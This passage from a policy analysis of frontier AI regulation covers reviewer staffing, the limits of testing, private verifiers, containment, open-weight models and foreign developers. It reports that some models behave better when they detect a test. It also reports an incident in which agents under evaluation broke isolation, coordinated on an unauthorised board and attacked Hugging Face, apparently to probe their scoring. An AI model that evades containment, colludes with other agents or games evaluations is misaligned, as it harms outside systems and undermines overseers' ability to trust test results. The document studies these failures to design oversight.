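Congress could get most of the benefit with less of the danger by giving CAISI's director a fixed term and requiring staff to send each finding to the relevant congressional committees and the White House at the same time. Officials could then act quickly on a warning but could not easily suppress it.

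### What the tests can't settle

Even a well-staffed regulator would have to judge some dangers without agreed methods. The Institute for Security and Technology finds no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers are more mature, but experts haven't agreed on those either.

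A legal definition may take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't decided which incidents companies must report. Whoever defines a dangerous AI model will have a lot of influence over the industry. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with developers. The Institute accepts that companies must contribute, but it wants CAISI to publish the methods and have the final say.

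Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that cheap tests may understate a model's cyber risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Suppose a model succeeds at a particular attack in 1% of attempts. Ten attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, a hundred have a 63% chance, and about 300 have a 95% chance. An attacker who can keep trying for a month may discover an ability that the official test missed.

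Computing costs little for a single test but can become a large expense when a reviewer runs many. The Institute for Security and Technology considers it a smaller expense than staff, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. UK AISI's trials of Mythos Preview on one simulated network used up to a billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. But 100 such tests on each of 30 models would cost $30 million a year, more than NIST requested for all of CAISI. UK AISI has released a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough and continues where uncertainty remains high, which should allow more testing for the same money.

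Some models can detect when they are being tested. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that models were less likely to act deceptively when their written reasoning identified the situation as a possible test. Good behaviour during an evaluation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. More realistic tests help, but they are harder to build, and models may still detect clues that testers overlooked.

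So a regulator can usually learn more from a bad result than from a good one, provided the testers have checked that the model didn't cheat. This is a problem for a pass-or-fail licence, because the regulator has to turn an uncertain measurement into a yes or a no. The licensing rules should at least fix the number of attempts and the computing budget, and let the regulator reopen a pass when someone finds a better way to bring out the model's abilities. Otherwise two developers could get different decisions for equally dangerous models because one set of testers stopped sooner.

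Under advisory testing, testers can report uncertainty more honestly, because they can give a range and explain their doubts. But a developer with a launch date will tend to treat an uncertain result as permission to release the model. Under a licence, the same uncertainty keeps the model off the market. Better tests would narrow this gap, but for now, choosing between the two systems largely means choosing whether models can be released when their test results are uncertain.

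### Private verifiers: who pays, who chooses and who checks

A government that can't hire enough reviewers may let private firms do the work. These firms can pay higher salaries, but they recruit from the same small group of experts, so at first they may take people away from the regulator.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | Who checks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI or UK AISI | Taxpayers | The government | Ministers or officials, and legislators |
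| FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | An under secretary, who can revoke the licence |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer | The developer | Nobody in advance, because evaluators certify their own competence |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer | No accrediting body |
| White House Accord | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board |

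Under all four private arrangements, the developer can drop a reviewer it finds too strict. The regulator could prevent this by assigning reviewers, ideally rotating them every few years. The threat of losing a licence, though strong in principle, would be weaker in a market with only three or four verifiers, because officials would hesitate to revoke a licence if that might leave several developers without a reviewer.

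American aviation shows the risk of relying on a company's own employees to review its products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees check parts of a design on its behalf. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people did this work at Boeing, and roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw them. In a 2016 survey, nearly four in ten of the Boeing employees who responded reported possible undue pressure.

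The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down if a sensor showed it climbing too steeply. Boeing first described the software to the FAA as a limited system that would rarely operate. It later made the software work at lower speeds and move the tail about four times as far, but key FAA officials didn't learn the full extent of the change. One faulty sensor could set the system off. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

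After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on the software. Delegation was only part of the failure, because by then the FAA had its own estimate of the danger and the legal power to act on it.

There is also a good case for delegation. American aviation had become very safe under this system, and in 2019 the FAA's acting head said the agency would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself. AI governance doesn't yet need anything like that many people, since there are only about five frontier developers. AI verifiers would also come from outside the company, unlike Boeing's reviewers. But they would still depend on the developer for money and for its account of the product, as Boeing's reviewers did. Models also change after review,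 as the MAX software did.

Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people manufacturers appoint and by banning managers from interfering with them. An AI law could copy both rules and add random rechecks. If the regulator repeated one in five of the 30 reviews, it would need only about eight full-time reviewers. It would also keep the expertise needed to notice when a verifier was wrong. The FAA had partly lost that expertise.

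Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

### The break-in that happened before release

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported that this happened during an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

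A review at release could not have caught this, however good the reviewers, because the testing itself caused the harm. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities may make such accidents more likely.

A deadline for reporting incidents wouldn't have helped much either. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, and it told the public the next day. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have given OpenAI until 23 July. The main delay was the week between the end of the attack and when OpenAI found out who was responsible.

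Containment rules for the tests would have had a better chance. Before a developer runs an evaluation that encourages attacks, an outside engineer could try to break out of the test environment. The rules could also require the developer to monitor network traffic during the run and stop the test automatically if an agent reaches an outside system. They should also apply to government testers, since UK AISI had a similar accident with its own agents and still had security work to finish in October 2026.

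### Internal use

Internal use is hard to review because it has no launch date. A developer can copy a model, give it new tools and assign it to different work in one afternoon. If every change triggers a six-week review, the regulator will always be behind, even with 125 reviewers.

A resident team could follow these changes as they happen. Placing six government evaluators at each of five developers would take 30 people, compared with the 83 extra reviewers in the example above. The evaluators could read incident logs, attend safety meetings and call in a full review when a model took on riskier work. The SAFE AI outline includes such evaluators. They would still depend partly on what the company showed them, so the law would also need whistleblower protection and penalties for hiding a model.

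The duty to review a model should depend on how dangerous its use could be. A model that can change the developer's security systems or train its own successor should get a review before it starts, while one that summarises meetings for staff needs little attention.

### Open-weight models

A review of an open-weight model has to happen before publication to do much good. It should focus on what the model can do without its safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to ignore those safeguards. Testers should also fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks, since some users will do the same. This would add work, but testers could spend less time measuring how well refusals hold up, because the regulator would learn little from those results.

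Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the usual duties stop working. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that developers of open models can't observe incidents involving other people's copies, so a duty to report them has little effect. A user who retrains a published model may spend too little to count as a developer under any legal threshold. Officials can ask hosting sites to remove the weights and cloud companies to stop serving them, but private copies will remain.

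The government can still test a model after it is published. NIST reported that CAISI did this with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Such tests come too late to stop publication, but hospitals, banks and software companies can use the results to learn what attacks to prepare for.

### Foreign developers

Conditions on sales bind foreign companies best in a large market such as the United States or the EU, because a developer may choose not to launch in a smaller country. No country can use these conditions to inspect what a foreign developer does privately in its home country.

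Chip export controls can make it harder for a foreign developer to train a frontier model, but they give no information about the model's safety. Agreements between governments could provide some of that information. Allied testing bodies could also share the work. If the American and British bodies each led half of the 30 reviews and accepted the other's results, each would need about 21 reviewers instead of 42. They would first have to agree on methods and on how to protect company secrets, and a mistake by one would then affect both countries. A rival government is unlikely to agree soon to inspections of its developers' unreleased models.

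| Tool | Testing and internal use | Open-weight models | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Only if the agreement includes them | Before publication, by consent | Those that sign |
| Licence or compulsory review at release | No | Yes, before publication in the country | Those that sell in the country |
| Permit for training and internal use | Yes, if officials can detect violations | Yes, before publication | Only for work inside the country |
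| Containment rules for dangerous tests | Testing, but not other internal use | Tests before publication | Only for tests inside the country |
| Resident evaluators | Yes | Before publication | Only with the foreign government's consent |
| Incident reports | Yes, if the law counts incidents during tests | Weak after publication | Those that operate in the country |
| Government tests of published weights | No | Yes, after publication | Those that publish weights |
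| Chip export controls | Indirectly, by limiting training abroad | Indirectly, by limiting training abroad | Those that depend on the controlled chips |
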